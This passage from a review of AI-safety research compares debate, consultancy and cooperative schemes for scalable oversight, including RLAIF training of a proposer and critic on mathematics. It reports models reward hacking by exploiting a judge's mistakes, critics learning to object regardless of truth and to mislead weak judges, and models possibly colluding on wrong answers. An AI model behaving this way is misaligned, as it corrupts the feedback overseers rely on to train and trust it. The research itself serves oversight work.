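Debate beat consultancy in five of the eight rows and made no significant difference in the other three. One of the five successes is doubtful, because the gpt-oss judge did as well on mathematics from the solution alone as it did after a debate. Debate there only avoided the harm that one-sided advocacy had done. In the other four rows, debate was about five points or more ahead of both alternatives.

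Elasky and colleagues conclude that debate helps only when the judge's ability is above a threshold, which varies with the subject. A judge's ability to solve the problems does not by itself determine whether debate helps. Gemini 3 Flash could solve only 12.5 per cent of the logic puzzles alone but benefited greatly, while Qwen3-4B could solve 52 per cent of the programming problems and didn't benefit. The weaker judges lacked the habit of checking. In the correct verdicts on code that Elasky and colleagues reviewed, the gpt-oss judge had checked the solution itself 67 to 82 per cent of the time without a critic, but only 16 to 31 per cent of the time with one, because it summarised the criticism instead.

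Even the stronger judges relied heavily on the critic. The larger Qwen judge's recall was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when it was wrong, although the problems the critic gets wrong are probably harder for the judge too. Elasky and colleagues suspect that the judges often accept what the critic says without checking it. The threshold remains a hypothesis because the evidence comes from so few pairs of models.

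In the discussion under their post, Julian Michael, who led the 2023 story debates, objected that macro-F1 favours a judge who divides its verdicts evenly, even if it is guessing. If half the solutions are correct, a judge who accepts solutions at random scores 0.5 if it accepts half of them and about 0.4 if it accepts 90 per cent. A critic makes judges accept fewer solutions, so it could raise the score without improving their judgment. Elasky and colleagues calculated that this would explain only about one of the 14 points the larger Qwen pair gained on code. Plain accuracy also rose, though less than macro-F1, by 7.6 points for that pair, about 11 on the logic puzzles, and 2.5 and 5.0 in the two successful mathematics rows.

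Michael also thought that a critic who may agree is more like an additional grader than an opponent. Elasky and colleagues accept that their game is not adversarial. They did not train the models, so their results show that a critic can improve the reward signal, but not what happens once models optimise against that signal.

### Training a proposer and a critic on mathematics

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) took that step. RLAIF (reinforcement learning from AI feedback) is RLHF with a model as the judge instead of a human. Its main weakness is reward hacking, in which the trained model learns to exploit the judge's mistakes rather than get better at the task.

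The Google DeepMind team used problems like those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a difficult school competition. One model, similar to Gemini 2.5 Flash, learned to act as both proposer and critic. The proposer wrote a solution, and the critic wrote an objection of at most 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run. The judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed the same throughout. The judge could solve about two thirds of the problems itself, slightly more than the proposer could at first, but the proposer soon overtook it.

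The judge voted eight times on whether the proposer's final answer was correct. If six votes were in favour, the proposer's reward was 0.75 and the critic's 0.25. For comparison, the team trained one proposer without a critic and another with the correct answers in place of the judge.

| Source of the reward | Best accuracy on new problems (%) |
|---|---|
| Judge, no critic | 72.6 |
| Judge, with critic | 74.7 |
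| Correct answers | 77.3 |

The critic closed 45 per cent of the gap between training with the judge alone and training with the correct answers. This gain is only about two points and comes from four runs with a critic and three without. The team acknowledges that its statistics overstate the certainty because they treat several attempts at the same problem as independent.

After the peak, the proposer's accuracy fell without a critic, even as the judge's rewards kept rising, but stayed close to its best level with one. This difference matters more than the higher peak because developers with no answer key can't see when accuracy starts to fall, so they need a method that doesn't depend on stopping at the right moment. Slower learning may account for part of the difference, since the team used a quarter of the usual learning rate for debate and spent only half of each batch on the proposer's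 solutions. That could delay a decline, but it would not by itself explain the higher peak.

In most runs, the instructions told the critic to confirm correct solutions, but its reward went up only when the judge rejected a solution, so it learned to object whether or not the solution was correct. Some critics also learned to exploit the judge, which is why the team needed the word limits. In the announcement of *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, the team compares the ideal critic to a lawyer who argues one side whatever the truth. After training, developers would keep only the proposer's first answer, so a misleading critic does harm only if it distorts the training rewards. Elasky and colleagues plan a different reward, which would be zero when the two models agree, except that both would be penalised for agreeing on a wrong answer.

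The judge may limit how much a critic can achieve. In a separate test, the team based the critic's rewards on the correct answers. A critic rewarded for recognising wrong solutions learned to do so, but one rewarded for convincing the judge of the right verdict improved only slowly.

The team made the judge very weak by switching off its private reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than fifty words. Letting the proposer answer the critique then improved both the verdicts and the accuracy of the solutions. A reply didn't help with the normal judge. Elasky and colleagues likewise found that further speeches hardly ever changed a verdict in the pairings where debate worked. Replies may therefore matter most for judges who can't check a solution alone, which is the situation debate is meant for.

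In a 2026 research update on reinforcement learning in debate games, Wells and colleagues reported a less reassuring result from a similar experiment. According to *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, their proposer became more accurate at competition mathematics while the critic increasingly exploited the judge. The Google DeepMind team points to the experiment's easier problems, most of which the Qwen model could already solve and judge. Wells and colleagues limited the model's reasoning to 768 tokens, which the team believes was meant to leave room for improvement.

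A proposer can improve while the verdicts get worse, because training depends on the difference in reward between better and worse attempts. If a judge accepts 30 per cent of correct solutions and 10 per cent of wrong ones, correct solutions receive three times as much reward on average, even though the judge rejects most of them. The Google DeepMind team saw something similar when it told the critic to mislead a weakened judge. The verdicts were worse, but the proposer reached about the same accuracy.

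### Does the critic need training?

The original argument for debate depends on both sides improving together. The Google DeepMind team supports this with preliminary runs in which an untrained critic was no better than having no critic. Arcadia Alignment found otherwise in 2026, using a substitute for training that needs fewer resources. For each problem, a judge scored every combination of solution and critique from a large pool. The researchers then calculated how accurate the proposer would be if it always submitted the highest-scoring of, for example, ten solutions, and whether that accuracy changed if the critic also picked its most damaging critique.

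On programming problems, selecting solutions that pleased the judge made the proposer win more often, but its solutions were correct less often. Adding an ordinary critic prevented this. Also selecting the critic's strongest objections made no measurable difference. If that held up in training, developers could use a fixed critic and avoid the difficulty of training two roles at once.

The main results cover only 28 problems, and the researchers say they could not have detected a small benefit. Unlike selection, training can also produce tactics that the model would never otherwise have tried, so a fixed critic might fail later in a long training run. On formal proofs, giving the proposer more time to think worked better than adding a critic, so debate has to be judged against other uses of the same computing power.

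### Settling the disagreement instead

In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) replaced competitive debate with collaboration. Two models that have given different answers try to find the exact point on which they disagree, and each may then keep its answer or adopt the other's. They stop when they agree or after five turns, and a weaker model gives the verdict. In the debates used for comparison, each model had to keep defending its first answer.

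The questions were at expert level, and exactly one of the two models had answered each of them correctly.

| Help for the judge | Judge accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 19.6 |
| Debate | 49.2 |
| Two independent cases | 57.0 |
| Cooperation | 62.1 |

After a debate, judges did no better than chance at choosing between the two answers. The cooperative method scored much higher, but the judge contributed very little to it. When the two models agreed, GPT-4o-mini, as judge, accepted their answer in 605 of 607 cases. The stronger model in each pair was initially right on 64.6 per cent of the questions, so always taking its answer would have been slightly more accurate than the cooperative method.

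Jiang and colleagues assume that both models are honestly looking for the truth, and warn that the models may agree on a wrong answer. They argue that debate is just as vulnerable to dishonest models. That is true if the models collude, as the Google DeepMind team also accepts. But debate, unlike cooperation, rewards a model for exposing the other's mistakes. This study involved no training, so it can't show whether the models would keep cooperating honestly once they were rewarded for agreeing.

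### Which verdicts people have checked

The hidden stories are the only one of these tasks with a substantial set of human verdicts on debates between language models, collected by Khan and colleagues. Arnesen and colleagues trained their judge on those verdicts but did not report showing their trained models' debates to people. The 2026 experiments on mathematics, logic and code all used machine judges. Human judges in Rein's pilots saw debates about code, but with different problems and assigned answers.

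Results on the stories show that a machine judge can overstate how much debate helps people. In the main trial by Khan and colleagues, debate's lead over consultancy was more than twice as large with the machine judge as with people. A machine judge can also understate the benefit. In the study by Carro and colleagues, debates helped people but made some models less accurate.

If developers do use older models to judge newer ones, as the Google DeepMind team expects, experiments with machine judges will match how debate is used in practice. Someone must still check whether well-informed people would accept the judge's verdicts. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* acknowledges that its judge and debaters had similar designs and training data, and that the gap between people and a superhuman system may cause different failures. A machine judge may easily follow an explanation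 that a layperson could not, or overlook a mistake because it would have made the same one.

Training also rewards debaters for finding and exploiting the weaknesses of the judge that scores them. An experiment with a machine judge can show whether debate protects against that judge's weaknesses, but it can't show which weaknesses people have or how quickly a debater would find them. A fairly easy test would be to show people debates from the beginning and end of a training run. If human judges were more accurate on the later debates, the debaters would have learned something more useful than how to get rewards from a machine judge.
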